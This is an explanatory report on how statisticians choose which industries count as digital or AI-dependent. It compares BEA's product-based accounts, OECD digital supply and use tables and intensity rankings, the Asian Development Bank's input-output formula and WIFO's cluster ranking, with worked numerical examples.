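# Which industries count as AI-dependent, and how the choice shapes estimates of AI-driven productivity

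## What does it mean to measure a technology's economic weight from the bottom up?

Economists often measure a technology's economic weight from the bottom up. They pick the industries that make the technology or rely on it, add up their output or employment, and report the sum as a share of the economy's total. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, used this method in 2018 to estimate the size of the digital economy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since sorted industries by their use of digital technology and, later, of AI. Similar indicators are used in forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity.

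Official statistics do not include a list of AI-dependent industries, so researchers have to make their own. GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year, is broken down into industries such as farming, banking and car making, with no row for "digital" or AI. Because of this gap, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's effects indirectly, through the industries that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) already tracks.

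Statisticians are working on official measures of AI's economic weight. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is compiling an AI account, following the approach in its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The international rulebook for GDP, the System of National Accounts, has a new 2025 edition. Its draft chapter on the subject, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, treats AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately. The target window for adoption is 2029–2030, according to the IMF's *Release of New Standards for Macroeconomic Statistics (BPM7)* (2025). The new item will cover AI as an asset that firms own, and will not identify the industries that depend on AI.

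### One producer, one industry

Statistical offices assign every producer to an industry using an official classification (ISIC worldwide, NACE in Europe, NAICS in North America). According to slides from the United Nations Statistics Division (UNSD, 2025), which maintains ISIC, only a producer's principal activity determines its industry. The principal activity is the one that contributes most to the producer's value added.

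A hypothetical bank produces €100 million of output in a year, made up of €90 million of banking services and €10 million of software that its own programmers write and that it will use for years. It buys €40 million of electricity, advertising, legal advice and other inputs from other firms. Its value added is the difference, €60 million. Subtracting the purchases avoids counting the lawyers' fees in both the law firm's figures and the bank's. Value added summed over all industries gives GDP, apart from taxes and subsidies on products.

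All €60 million is counted under finance, although the programmers account for part of it, say €8 million (their €10 million of software less €2 million of purchases). Suppose the bank closes the department, and the same people set up a company and sell the bank the same code at the same price. GDP and the work being done are unchanged, but €8 million has moved from finance to computer programming. Any measure of the digital economy that counts software firms but not banks therefore grows by €8 million.

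Statisticians can limit this problem by classifying parts of a firm separately, down to the establishment, a single site with a single activity. UNSD concedes that whether they can do so often depends on the records they can get.

If the same bank's staff work 500,000 hours in the year, its labour productivity is €60 million of value added divided by 500,000, or €120 an hour. If value added rises by 5% after inflation the next year while hours stay the same, labour productivity also rises by 5%. Some of that rise may come from more equipment. If the bank has 6% more capital (buildings, machines, software), and capital earns a third of its value added, economists credit the extra capital with a third of 6%, or 2 percentage points of the growth. The other 3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. With industry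 data, economists often start from output instead of value added and also subtract the contribution of purchased inputs.

How an AI tool is counted in this calculation can depend on the length of its licence. The United Nations draft treats a software licence that runs for more than a year as an asset of the user, and so as part of capital. It treats a shorter one as a purchased service, which is subtracted in calculating the user's value added.

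Supply and use tables give more detail than industry totals. In the layout that van de Ven (2022) teaches in a course on national accounts, the supply table has a row for each product, showing which industries make it and how much the country imports. The use table shows who buys each product and gives each industry's value added. In principle, then, a statistician can see when the finance industry makes software. How much else the tables show depends on how finely they divide products. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), also at BEA, point out that the American tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for engineering services. BEA would need outside data to measure AI and other activities hidden in such broad categories.

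### What earns an industry its place

*A roadmap toward a common framework for measuring the Digital Economy* (Hatem, Ker and Mitchell, 2020), an OECD report for the G20 group of large economies, has the fullest discussion of how to choose which industries to count. It distinguishes bottom-up definitions from top-down ones.

To measure a technology's economic weight from the bottom up, statisticians select industries or firms by what they make or how they make it, then add up their value added or jobs. Selecting by product gives a short list of computer makers, telecoms companies and software publishers. Selecting by input also brings in industries that use digital equipment, software, data or related skills, whatever they sell.

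Top-down definitions start from trends, such as businesses moving to online platforms or government services moving to the internet, and focus on how far those trends have spread through the economy and society. Hatem and colleagues find them useful for policy debate but ill suited to measurement, because they are open-ended and seldom align with GDP. The European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index is a top-down approach that does yield numbers, blending indicators such as skills and online public services into a single score. A government can use the index to compare its country with its neighbours, but not to find out how much value added the digital economy generates or how many people work in it.

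The line between top-down and bottom-up approaches is not always clear. Hatem and colleagues classify Australia's approach as top-down in one passage and as bottom-up a few pages later.

Their own proposal is a set of nested measures, each with its own rationale.

The core measure covers producers of digital services and of information and communication technology (ICT) goods. Its advantages are mostly practical. It matches an ICT sector that ISIC already defines, many statistical offices already publish the figures, and it requires only a yes-or-no judgment about whether a product is digital. However, it omits much of what most people mean by the digital economy.

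The narrow measure adds firms that rely on digital inputs. It is broader than the "narrow" bottom-up definitions above, which mostly go by product. It includes these firms because digital technology has created businesses that make no ICT products but could not exist without them, such as the platforms that match drivers with passengers. Under the roadmap, a firm qualifies if its activity arose only because of digital inputs, a test taken from Bukht and Heeks, two researchers at Manchester.

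The broad measure adds firms whose production has been "significantly enhanced" by digital inputs. Banks, for example, still gather funds and pass them on, but in many countries they now do so quite differently. Without the word "significantly", nearly every business with an email account would qualify. The roadmap gives countries some discretion over which firms qualify. Digital tools have transformed farming and mining in some places and hardly changed them in others, so a fixed worldwide list that included mining would exaggerate the digital economy of a country with large, low-tech mines.

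The scheme has two final measures. One also includes activity outside GDP, such as the use of free online services. The other counts whatever customers order or receive digitally, regardless of who produces it, so it may count only some of a firm's sales.

The core, narrow and broad measures each include a whole firm or leave it out. This rule is sound because statisticians who divided firms into digital and non-digital parts could easily count some value added twice. Hatem and colleagues expect the misclassified amount to be immaterial. That seems right for a maker of routers, but it is harder to accept for the invented bank, because the core and narrow measures exclude it and the broad one probably counts its full €60 million, including what its branch cashiers contribute.

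### The price of a long list

Statisticians can compile short lists of industries, but these miss businesses that use the technology. The Australian statistics bureau acknowledged that its 2019 estimate of the digital economy left out Uber. Long lists include such businesses but may include too much else. In *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2018), IMF staff warned that if the digital economy covers every activity that uses digitised data, it covers the whole of a modern economy. They instead measured a smaller "digital sector" of ICT suppliers, online platforms and the services that platforms make possible, and estimated it at under 10% of most economies.

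The IMF staff also collected cases in which researchers had sized the same economy under different definitions:

| What the figure measures | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, share of business turnover, 2015 | 7.7% (online stores, online services, internet-related ICT services) | 87% (every business with an online presence) |
| Netherlands, share of business employment, 2015 | 4.4% (same list) | 86% (same list) |
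| China, share of GDP | 5% (ICT industries, 2012) | 30% (ICT production plus digital inputs to other industries, 2016) |
| United Kingdom, share of business employment, 2010–12 | 3.7% (official ICT classification) | 8.9% (researchers' expanded ICT classification) |

The Dutch turnover figure grows elevenfold. The two Chinese figures are less directly comparable because they come from different years. The British row may be the most informative, because both of its lists are meant to cover only the ICT sector, yet one is more than twice the other. So even estimates that count only makers can differ substantially.

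How the digital economy is defined affects its measured growth as well as its measured size. Hatem and colleagues compare official or semi-official estimates that put the digital economy in 2017 at 5.8% of GDP in Australia, 6.9% in the United States and 32.9% in China. China's share had risen from 20.3% in 2011, while the other two had stayed broadly stable. They attribute these gaps to differences in definition, since China's figure includes value added that digital technology generates in other industries.

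A list that follows the technology as it spreads also needs regular revision, because firms move from one tier to the next as they change how they work. Each revision can break the data series, making it hard for an economist comparing 2015 with 2025 to separate growth within industries from the addition of new industries to the list.

### Making, being able to use, using

Much of the disagreement over which industries to list comes from confusing who makes a technology, who could use it, and who does use it.

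AI's makers are the firms that develop models and the suppliers of the chips, data centres and software behind them. The core measure addresses questions about these makers, and it is also the measure BEA has available. Arora separates the production of AI, which includes data centre construction and algorithm development, from its use and from its impact on workers and productivity. The experimental statistics concern production.

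Economists describe which industries could use AI by their exposure, meaning the share of an industry's tasks that AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses it. The invented bank has high exposure if its staff spend their days writing code, letters and credit reports, even if its management has forbidden AI tools. The 2020 roadmap has no tier for exposure because it sorts firms by the inputs they already use.

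Adoption is the share of firms, or of activity, that uses AI in practice. The roadmap's narrow and broad measures come closest to capturing this, though they include only firms that rely on digital inputs or gain significantly from them, not every firm that uses them.

The answers can differ widely within one country and one year. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, while most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. A list of heavy users would therefore still be short, even though a list of AI producers would show rapid growth. A list of exposed industries could already be long, because exposure does not depend on adoption.

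A technology's economic weight is separate from its effect on productivity. Hatem and colleagues state that their broad measure determines which producers to include and does not estimate how much extra value added digital technology creates. Suppose the invented bank would have produced €57 million of value added without its digital tools, instead of €60 million. The broad measure records the full €60 million, although the tools contributed €3 million. To estimate that contribution, an economist needs to know how much the technology changes output in each industry that uses it, which a list of industries does not include.

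## How do statistical agencies decide which industries are digital?

Agencies usually derive their list of digital industries from other information. BEA chooses which products are digital, then identifies the industries that make them. The OECD groups producers by how they deal with their customers, and the Asian Development Bank traces purchases between industries. A shop or a taxi service can count as part of the digital economy under one of these methods but not another.

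### Choosing products, then finding their makers

BEA published its first estimates of the digital economy in March 2018 as groundwork for a satellite account, which is a separate account, consistent with GDP, that brings together activity from many industries. In *Defining and Measuring the Digital Economy*, Barefoot, Curtis and colleagues (2018) first defined the digital economy as the infrastructure that computer networks need, the buying and selling that takes place over them, and digital media. They then chose just over 200 of the roughly 5,000 categories of goods and services in the American supply and use tables, relying on outside research and their own judgement.

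BEA then used the supply table to add up each industry's digital output. The table does not break down value added by product, so BEA assumed that it is proportional to output. If digital products make up a tenth of an industry's output, BEA counts a tenth of the industry's value added, jobs and pay as part of the digital economy.

BEA's definition covers in-house software, which makes up a tenth of the invented bank's output, so the method would count a tenth of the bank's €60 million of value added, or €6 million, as digital. The programmers actually account for €8 million, because they buy fewer inputs relative to their output than the rest of the bank does. The estimate is rough, but counting only software firms would have given zero.

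Many product categories mix digital and other goods, such as one that combines video games with non-digital electronic toys. For the first estimates, the team kept only categories that were wholly or mainly digital, because they had no data for splitting the rest. They left out data centres and chip factories because they could not separate them from other construction. They also left out internet-connected devices. A connected refrigerator may let its owner reorder food, but its main job is still to keep food cold. The advertising revenue of free websites was excluded as well.

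The tables already included the value of ride dispatching, but BEA could not tell how much of it to count as digital. The Australian estimate that omitted Uber had a similar gap.

On this basis the digital economy came to 6.5% of American GDP in 2016. Infrastructure, which included software, telecoms and support services, made up almost 89% of that.

BEA began to count partly digital categories in 2020. For retailing, it took the online share of sales in each line of business from a Census Bureau survey and applied it to retailers' margins, the difference between what they charge for goods and what they pay for them (Nicholson 2020, *New Digital Economy Estimates*). It did the same for wholesalers. The calculation assumes that a retailer earns the same margin online as in its stores, which is doubtful where delivery is free or online prices are lower.

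The measured size of the digital economy rose even though its definition did not change. BEA had earlier estimated the 2017 gross output of e-commerce and digital media together at $316 billion, but its new estimate for e-commerce alone was $784 billion. In the new series, which also drew on better data for cloud services, the digital economy made up 7.3% of GDP in 2005, the first year covered. That was higher than the 6.5% reported in the first paper for 2016, the last year of the original series.

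The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023), the most recent account, covers 2017 to 2022 and sorts products into infrastructure, e-commerce, priced digital services such as cloud computing, and the services of civilian federal agencies that directly support the digital economy. BEA's infographic *Digital Economy* puts the total at $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0% of GDP, with 8.9 million jobs supported. Because BEA derives the industries from the products, some large contributors are industries few people would call digital. Wholesalers had 22% of the jobs, the same share as the whole information sector.

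In its November 2022 release, BEA put the digital economy's 2021 share of GDP at 10.3%, higher than the 10.0% it later reported for 2022. The two figures are not comparable, because BEA revised its estimates for 2017 to 2021 when it added 2022, using updated national accounts and new data on e-commerce and cloud revenue. The digital economy's value added grew by 6.3% after inflation in 2022, compared with 1.9% for GDP.

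BEA does not seem to have updated the account since December 2023. Its *Digital Economy* web page lists no later release, though it has no notice that the account has ended. The page now opens with research on AI. The latest official figure is four years old.

An account built this way includes industries based on what they sell. A farm that runs on software but sells its grain by phone therefore adds nothing to the 10.0%. Barefoot and colleagues listed digital inputs to production among the topics for future work.

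### How, what and who

The OECD's *Handbook on Compiling Digital Supply and Use Tables* (2023) deliberately avoids a single definition of the digital economy. A full definition would cover nearly the whole economy, as IMF staff had warned, and there is no agreement on a narrower one. The statisticians who designed the tables concluded that they could make digital transactions visible sooner than they could get countries to agree on a boundary, and they left countries some choice over which parts to add up.

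Statisticians start with a country's ordinary supply and use tables. They move amounts already in the tables to new rows and columns, and the totals stay the same.

The "how" is the nature of the transaction, meaning whether the customer orders the product digitally, either directly from the seller or through a platform, and whether the seller delivers it over a network. Orders through a website or an electronic link between firms count as digital, but orders by phone or ordinary email do not. A burger ordered through an app counts as digitally ordered, even though it is a physical product.

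The "what" is the product. The tables have separate lines for ICT goods and digital services, including lines for cloud computing and for the matching services that platforms sell. Other lines cover data and free digital services, which GDP excluded under the accounting rules in force when the OECD wrote the handbook.

The "who" consists of seven new industries, which the OECD defines in a later chapter. They cut across the official classification:

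| New industry | What puts a producer in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally enabling industry | It makes ICT goods or services | A telecoms company |
| Intermediation platforms charging a fee | It matches buyers with sellers for a fee and never owns what they trade | A ride-hailing company |
| Data- and advertising-driven platforms | It gives users a free service and earns mainly from adverts or data | A search engine |
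| Producers dependent on platforms | It makes most of its sales through platforms | A driver who finds passengers through an app |
| E-tailers | It buys and resells goods and receives most of its orders digitally | An online bookshop |
| Financial firms operating mainly digitally | It provides financial services mostly online | A peer-to-peer lending platform |
| Other producers operating only digitally | It deals with customers only online | An online-only university |

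The digitally enabling industry is the ICT sector and matches the core measure in the G20 roadmap. The other six industries group producers by how they do business, so an online-only university and an online-only bookmaker fall in the same industry, although ISIC classifies them separately. For an Uber ride, the scheme records the platform's fee under the platform industry and the ride under producers dependent on platforms, which include the driver.

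Statistics Canada compiled such tables for 2019. Canadian output that year, including purchased inputs, was C$4,065 billion. The new digital industries produced 5.0% of it, customers ordered 6.8% of it digitally, and producers delivered 2.4% of it digitally. Each of these shares could serve as a measure of the size of the digital economy.

The figures also cover different activities. Digital industries made only 27% of the output that customers ordered digitally, so nearly three-quarters came from producers that the "who" columns leave out. Customers ordered only 36% of the digital industries' output digitally. The digitally enabling industry probably accounts for much of this low share, since it includes telecoms companies even if their customers sign contracts in a shop.

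Few countries will fill in every cell. The OECD's database has more than 90 products, and splitting them all by type of transaction would take 540 extra rows. The handbook therefore lists a few priorities, including digitally ordered household spending and the value added of the seven industries. Statisticians can also track each industry's spending on digital products, which the OECD recommends as an indicator of how far digital technology has spread, because nobody can measure exactly how much value added the technology creates.

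### Tracing purchases between industries

The Asian Development Bank's *Capturing the Digital Economy* (2021) proposes a method that takes suppliers into account. The bank starts with five groups of core digital products (hardware, software, web publishing, telecoms, and specialised and support services) and treats the industries that mainly make them as a single digital sector. It then uses an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other, to trace the value added behind each final purchase. For a phone sold to a household, this includes value added by the phone maker, the glassworks that supplied the screen, and the power company that supplied the glassworks.

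The bank's staff give the formula in a presentation with the same title, the Asian Development Bank's *Capturing the Digital Economy* (2022):

GDP(digital) = iᵀv̂Bŷε₁ + iᵀ(v̂Bŷ)ᵀε₁ − [diag(v̂Bŷ)]ᵀε₁ + (i − ε₁)ᵀv̂Bŷr̂ε₂

The formula's central term is v̂Bŷ, a grid with a row and a column for every industry. Each cell holds the value added that the row's industry contributed to the final products of the column's industry. Here v is value added per euro of an industry's output, and y is final demand, meaning purchases by households, governments, investors and foreign customers. B, the Leontief inverse, gives the output that every industry must produce, directly and through chains of suppliers, for one euro of each final product. It equals (I − A)⁻¹, where A lists what each industry buys from the others per euro of its own output. To select and add up cells, the formula also uses i, a column of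 ones, and ε₁, which picks out the digital sector.

An invented economy has two industries, the digital sector and the rest of the economy. For each euro of output, the digital sector buys 50 cents of inputs from the rest of the economy and adds 50 cents of value. The rest of the economy buys 10 cents of digital inputs and 45 cents of its own products, and adds 45 cents of value. Final buyers spend €100 billion on digital products and €900 billion on everything else.

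To deliver one euro of digital products to a final buyer, the digital sector must produce €1.10, because its suppliers use some of its products too. The rest of the economy must produce €1.00. Half of the €1.10 is value added, which gives 55 cents, and 45% of the €1.00 gives 45 cents. The same steps for the other product give 10 cents of digital value added and 90 cents of other value added. Multiplying by final spending fills the grid:

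| Value added, € billion | In final digital products | In other final products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the digital sector | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| By the rest of the economy | 45 | 810 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The formula's first term is the total of the first column, €100 billion, which is all the value added that goes into final digital products. The second is the total of the first row, €145 billion, which is the digital sector's value added, whichever final products it goes into. Both totals include the €55 billion in the cell where the row and column meet, so the third term subtracts it once, leaving €190 billion.

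The fourth term covers investment. National accounts treat a new building as a final purchase, so the tables do not record it among the digital sector's inputs. Suppose €10 billion of the €900 billion is the digital sector's spending on buildings. The rest of the economy produces 90% of that value, so the fourth term adds €9 billion. This brings the digital economy to €199 billion, or 19.9% of GDP, compared with 14.5% for the digital sector alone.

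Shares calculated this way do not add up to 100%. If statisticians applied the first three terms to the rest of the economy as well, they would get €945 billion. Adding the digital €190 billion gives €1,135 billion in an economy of €1,000 billion, because value added that passes between the two parts is counted twice. BEA's 10.0% has no such overlap, so comparing the two figures could be misleading.

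The formula also does not identify the industries that depend on digital products. It excludes the €810 billion in the bottom right-hand cell, apart from the €9 billion for buildings, however heavily those industries use software. To measure the "digitally dependent" economy, the bank needs a second list of industries. Gajbhiye and Arora, two economists at the Reserve Bank of India, use such a list in *Measuring India's Digital Economy*. After applying the method, they add ten industries that an expert group on national accounts had named as digitally disrupted, treat each as entirely digital, and run the calculation again.

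For India in 2019, the share rises from 8.5% to 22.4% of value added, and the number of workers from 4.9 million to 62.4 million. The ten industries include land transport and education, so bus drivers and village teachers count as fully as programmers. The input-output calculation carefully tracks who supplied what, but most of the 22.4% comes from deciding in advance that these industries are digital.

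Even the core figure involves some guesswork. Several of the 35 industries in India's table are only partly digital, and Gajbhiye and Arora split these according to firms' revenue. They assume, much as BEA does, that the digital part of an industry buys the same mix of inputs as the rest.

### A British attempt to classify firms

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had long relied on a list of official industry codes, plus people in digital occupations in other industries. It asked the consultancy Technopolis for a better method. In *Defining and Measuring the UK Digital Economy*, El-Rayyes, Rosemberg and colleagues (2024) found the codes too coarse to distinguish AI or cyber-security, and too slow to change. The codes also miss digital products that an engineering firm makes as a sideline. Yet the list includes book publishers and cinemas, because the department counts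 content and media as digital.

The codes can also be wrong. British businesses choose their own codes, and the ONS only sense-checks them when it uses them in official statistics. A company that designs electronics and pays others to build them may appear as a wholesaler.

The consultants compared four approaches in detail, and none met all of the department's needs. They liked the OECD tables because they use existing official data and allow comparison between countries. But statisticians must make assumptions to fill the new columns, and Britain has so few product codes that it is very hard to define industries by their inputs. The shortage of product codes matters for any list of AI-dependent industries, because making one requires knowing what industries buy.

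El-Rayyes and colleagues proposed classifying firms rather than industries. Their first tier covers firms that mainly produce digital content or ICT goods and services. The second covers firms that produce these alongside other things and also use more digital inputs than traditional firms do. Heavy use alone does not qualify a firm, so a haulier that runs entirely on software is excluded unless it also makes something digital. One approach they reviewed uses software to identify firms from the websites of about 2.2 million British organisations. This allows much finer distinctions than industry codes, but the websites have to be reread regularly, which costs money. The consultants see their definition as a complement to the OECD tables, which the ONS was already working on.

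*The OECD Going Digital Measurement Roadmap 2026* (OECD, 2026) lists ten actions for improving digital statistics. It too looks beyond the existing surveys, calling for new data infrastructure that can track digital activity and data flows promptly.

### The same retailer under each method

Suppose a clothing retailer buys clothes for €60 million a year and sells them for €100 million. Its output is the €40 million margin. It spends €10 million on rent, electricity and other inputs, including €2 million on software and cloud services, so its value added is €30 million. The retailer is typical of its industry and takes either 40% or 60% of its orders online.

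| Method | Retailer's value added counted as digital, 40% online | Same, 60% online |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, 2018 version | €0 | €0 |
| BEA, since 2020 | €12 million | €18 million |
| OECD tables, e-tailer column | €0 | €30 million |
| Asian Development Bank, core digital economy | €0 | €0 |
| Technopolis, both tiers | €0 | €0 |

BEA's first estimate included the margins of specialised online sellers but missed ordinary shops that also sold through a website. Its current estimate rises in step with online sales. The OECD tables reclassify the whole retailer as an e-tailer once digital orders pass half of its total, so a small change in how customers shop can move €30 million from ordinary retail to e-tailing. The tables would also show its online sales, €40 million or €60 million, in the digitally ordered rows, whichever column the retailer is in.

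The Asian Development Bank's core measure leaves out the retailer's own value added because the retailer sells to households, not to the digital sector. It includes the value that software and cloud companies added in supplying the retailer, which is at most €2 million plus any digital inputs to its other purchases. Retail does not seem to be among the ten disrupted industries either. In India those ten employ only 10.7% of workers, mostly in land transport and education. If the expert group had put retail on its list, the whole €30 million would count.

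If the retailer buys an AI service to plan its stock, the zeros in the table stay the same. BEA and the OECD would record the AI company's sales as digital output, and only the Asian Development Bank's formula would connect those sales with the sale of clothes.

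## How does the OECD rank industries by digital intensity?

The methods above measure the digital economy by what a producer sells, how customers order from it and whom it supplies. By those measures, a clothing retailer that plans its stock, pays its staff and runs its warehouses on software may still add little to the digital economy. In *A taxonomy of digital intensive sectors*, the OECD economists Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how far each industry had itself gone digital. They compared 36 industries, from farming to telecoms, over the years 2001 to 2015, based on what each industry invests in and buys, whom it employs and how it sells.

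### The seven indicators

Two of the indicators measure the shares of an industry's investment that go into ICT equipment, such as computers and network hardware, and into software. Another two measure the shares of its purchases from other firms that go to ICT goods and to ICT services, such as cloud computing. The same software can fall under either heading, depending on the length of the licence, so a ranking based only on investment would miss firms that rent their software by the month.

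The purchase indicators count the digital inputs an industry buys directly but, as Chiappini and Gaglio (2023) note in *Digital intensity, trade costs and exports' quality upgrading*, leave out those contained in other inputs. When a car maker buys a braking system with a computer in it, the whole purchase counts as a car part.

The fifth indicator is the number of robots relative to the workforce. The OECD's *Measuring the Digital Transformation* (2019) estimates robot numbers from the records of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. It starts from the federation's figure for the first year, adds each later year's sales and writes off 10% a year. An industry that has 1,000 robots and buys 200 the next year ends up with about 1,100. Until it is written off, a robot arm from 2005 counts for as much as a far more capable one from 2015. Service robots, such as those that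 carry supplies around hospitals, are not counted.

The sixth indicator is ICT specialists' share of employment, which represents the skills an industry needs to use the technology. The OECD's fairly short list of specialist jobs leaves out telecoms engineers, electronics technicians and IT trainers, all of whom Eurostat counts. According to *Eine neue Taxonomie zur Gliederung von Branchen nach ihrer IKT-Intensität* (Peneder, 2020), the OECD could include only jobs that countries on several continents record comparably.

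The last indicator is the share of turnover from online sales, which captures how firms deal with their customers. If clothing retailers went from taking 40% of their orders online to taking 60%, the indicator would rise gradually, without the jump at the halfway mark that occurs in the OECD's supply and use tables.

The figures behind the ranking are averages over 12 countries: Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and South Korea are missing, although both have large car industries. Each industry gets one score for all countries, so banking gets the same score in Italy as in Japan. Chiappini and Gaglio instead calculate a figure for each industry in each of 40 countries, but only for purchased digital inputs, because they want to measure what goes into production and not which technologies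 firms use.

### From seven indicators to four groups

The OECD's economists rank industries from least to most digital on each indicator, because indicators such as robots per worker and the share of online sales are in different units and can't be meaningfully added. The summary score gives every indicator equal weight. The economists then split the industries by score into four groups of equal size, called high, medium-high, medium-low and low.

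The OECD published the groups without the summary scores. Mucha and Seppälä (2021), in *Estimating firm digitalization*, rebuilt the scores from data the OECD had released and placed 35 of the 36 industries in the same group as the OECD did. They placed the other, transport equipment, one group lower.

The rebuilt scores fit a rule that divides an industry's average rank on the indicators by 36, the rank of the most digital industry. Finance scores 0.8222, which corresponds to an average rank of 29.6. Five whole-number ranks can average 29.6 but six or seven cannot, so finance seems to be ranked on only five indicators. Peneder reports that data on robots and online sales cover only some industries, and the OECD appears to leave missing indicators out of the average instead of counting them as zero.

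The table sets out the groups, with the rebuilt scores in brackets and transport equipment where the OECD puts it.

| Group | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Telecoms (0.88); IT and information services (0.82); finance and insurance (0.82); advertising and other business services (0.68); legal, accounting and similar services (0.66); administrative and support services (0.65); scientific research (0.62); other services (0.62); transport equipment (0.62) |
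| Medium-high | Publishing and broadcasting (0.62); wholesale and retail (0.59); furniture and other manufacturing (0.58); computers and electronics (0.56); public administration (0.53); machinery (0.53); electrical equipment (0.52); arts and recreation (0.49); wood, paper and printing (0.46) |
| Medium-low | Rubber and plastics (0.44); health care (0.43); textiles and clothing (0.42); residential care and social work (0.41); chemicals (0.41); education (0.39); metals (0.37); pharmaceuticals (0.37); coke and refined petroleum (0.35) |
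| Low | Food and drink (0.33); transport and storage (0.32); electricity and gas (0.30); water and waste (0.30); hotels and restaurants (0.29); construction (0.27); mining (0.24); real estate (0.07); farming, forestry and fishing (0.05) |

The OECD ranks industries by how they work rather than what they make. This helps explain why computer and electronics manufacturers, which lead lists of digital producers, come only thirteenth, behind retailers and wholesalers. In the OECD's reading of the seven indicators, only ICT services stand out clearly from the rest.

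Ranks don't show how far apart industries are. Mucha and Seppälä warn that their scores are meaningful only for ordering industries. Publishing and transport equipment have the same score to four decimal places, yet the OECD puts publishing in the second group and transport equipment in the first.

The groups are also relative. The OECD sorted industries for 2001–03 and again for 2013–15, and an industry could spend much more on software in the second period and still drop a group if others had digitalised faster. The top group has nine industries in each period, however digital the whole economy has become.

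### A car maker and a law firm

In this hypothetical example, one car maker makes up the whole car industry and one law firm the whole legal industry. The car maker has more robots per worker than any other industry but few ICT specialists, while the law firm has few robots but many ICT specialists. The table gives their invented ranks among the 36 industries, where 36 is the most digital.

| Indicator | Car maker | Law firm |
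|---|---|---|
| ICT equipment investment | 18 | 24 |
| Software investment | 26 | 28 |
| Purchased ICT goods | 25 | 14 |
| Purchased ICT services | 15 | 27 |
| Robots | 36 | 4 |
| ICT specialists | 12 | 30 |
| Online sales | 20 | 6 |
| **Average of all seven** | **21.7** | **19.0** |
| **Average without robots** | **19.3** | **21.5** |

The car maker is more digital than the law firm when all seven indicators are used, but less digital when robots are left out. Leaving out ICT specialists instead of robots would widen the car maker's lead, to 23.3 against 17.2. If robot figures were missing for law firms, and only the law firm's score skipped that indicator, the two would almost tie, at 21.7 and 21.5.

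Dropping one of the seven indicators reverses the order of two industries only if the gap between them on that indicator is more than seven times the gap between their averages. Here the gap on the robot indicator is 32 places and the averages differ by 2.7, so the order flips. Two industries can be at most 35 places apart on any indicator, so an industry that leads by five or more places on average (about 0.14 on the rebuilt scale) can't be overtaken when one indicator is dropped. Finance will stay ahead of mining whichever indicator is dropped. The middle of the list is much less secure, since transport equipment in the top group and arts and recreation near the bottom of the second are only 0.13 apart.

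The OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, ran an experiment that suggests the indicators often disagree. They used a 2018 survey of European businesses to score firms on in-house ICT capabilities, advanced functions such as data security, and website sophistication. Firms with strong capabilities tended to perform the advanced functions too, but neither was closely related to having a sophisticated website. Hotels scored high on websites, yet hotels and restaurants are in the bottom group of the OECD ranking. A ranking focused on how firms reach customers would move them up, while one focused on programmers would probably leave them there.

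### Makers, users and the Austrian ranking

The OECD ranks industries that make digital technology on the same list as those that use it, although economists had long separated the two. In 2002 Kevin Stiroh divided industries into producers of information technology, intensive users of it and the rest, to find out whether the productivity revival of the late 1990s extended beyond computer makers. Bart van Ark and his co-authors have used similar divisions, and Chiappini and Gaglio follow them in separating digital-producing from digital-using industries.

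The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) also keeps the distinction. WIFO's Peneder ranks industries by a single indicator, the share of ICT specialists in employment. His ranking updates a classification he published in 2003, which used figures from four countries. The new one uses an unpublished breakdown from Eurostat's labour force survey for 2011 to 2016, covering 77 industries across the 28 countries then in the European Union.

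Peneder groups industries by cluster analysis rather than cutting the list into equal groups. The method starts with each industry on its own and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until only one is left. The researcher then separates the groups that were joined across large distances. Suppose eight industries have ICT specialist shares of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 20% and 40%. Four equal groups would put the last two together, although one has twice the share of the other, and would separate 2% from 3%. With three clusters, 40% and 20% each stand alone and the other six industries form a single group.

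The real data are similarly lopsided, so Peneder ran the procedure three times, removing the industries with the highest shares after each of the first two rounds. This gave five ICT-producing industries (electronics, telecoms, programming, information services and computer repair) and a long list of ICT-using industries with high, medium or low shares. He had also hoped to divide the specialists by occupation, but Eurostat could not supply enough detail. He concedes that cluster analysis is less useful with only one variable, though the results then depend less on the exact version of the method.

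The two rankings agree about banks and car makers but differ on several other industries, some of them widely:

| Industry | OECD group | WIFO group |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | High | High |
| Car making | High, as part of transport equipment | High |
| Computers and electronics | Medium-high | ICT producer |
| Law, tax advice and auditing | High, together with consultants, architects and engineers | Very low |
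| Retail | Medium-high, together with wholesale | Very low |
| Landscaping | High, as part of administrative and support services | Very low |
| Electricity and gas | Low | High |

The second and fourth rows contradict the invented example, because in Europe car making has a high share of ICT specialists and law firms have hardly any. Law firms are probably in the OECD's top group partly because the OECD scores them in one industry with management consultants, whom Peneder rates high, and architects and engineers, whom he rates medium-high. Landscapers benefit from their grouping in the same way. Peneder's list avoids this problem by using narrower industries, but it relies on one indicator.

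Electricity and gas show the opposite pattern. The industry employs many ICT specialists, but power stations and grids probably take so much of its investment that computers make up only a small share. Some of the difference may also come from Eurostat's longer list of specialist jobs, which includes electronics mechanics.

A single indicator is easier to understand and update than seven, but a change in how firms organise their work can distort it more easily. If the invented bank closes its software department and buys the same code from its former staff, its share of ICT specialists falls. Banking then looks less digital in Peneder's ranking, although the bank runs on the same software. In the OECD's ranking, the fall affects one of five indicators. Software investment stays at €10 million, because the national accounts count long-lasting software as investment whether a firm writes it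 or buys it.

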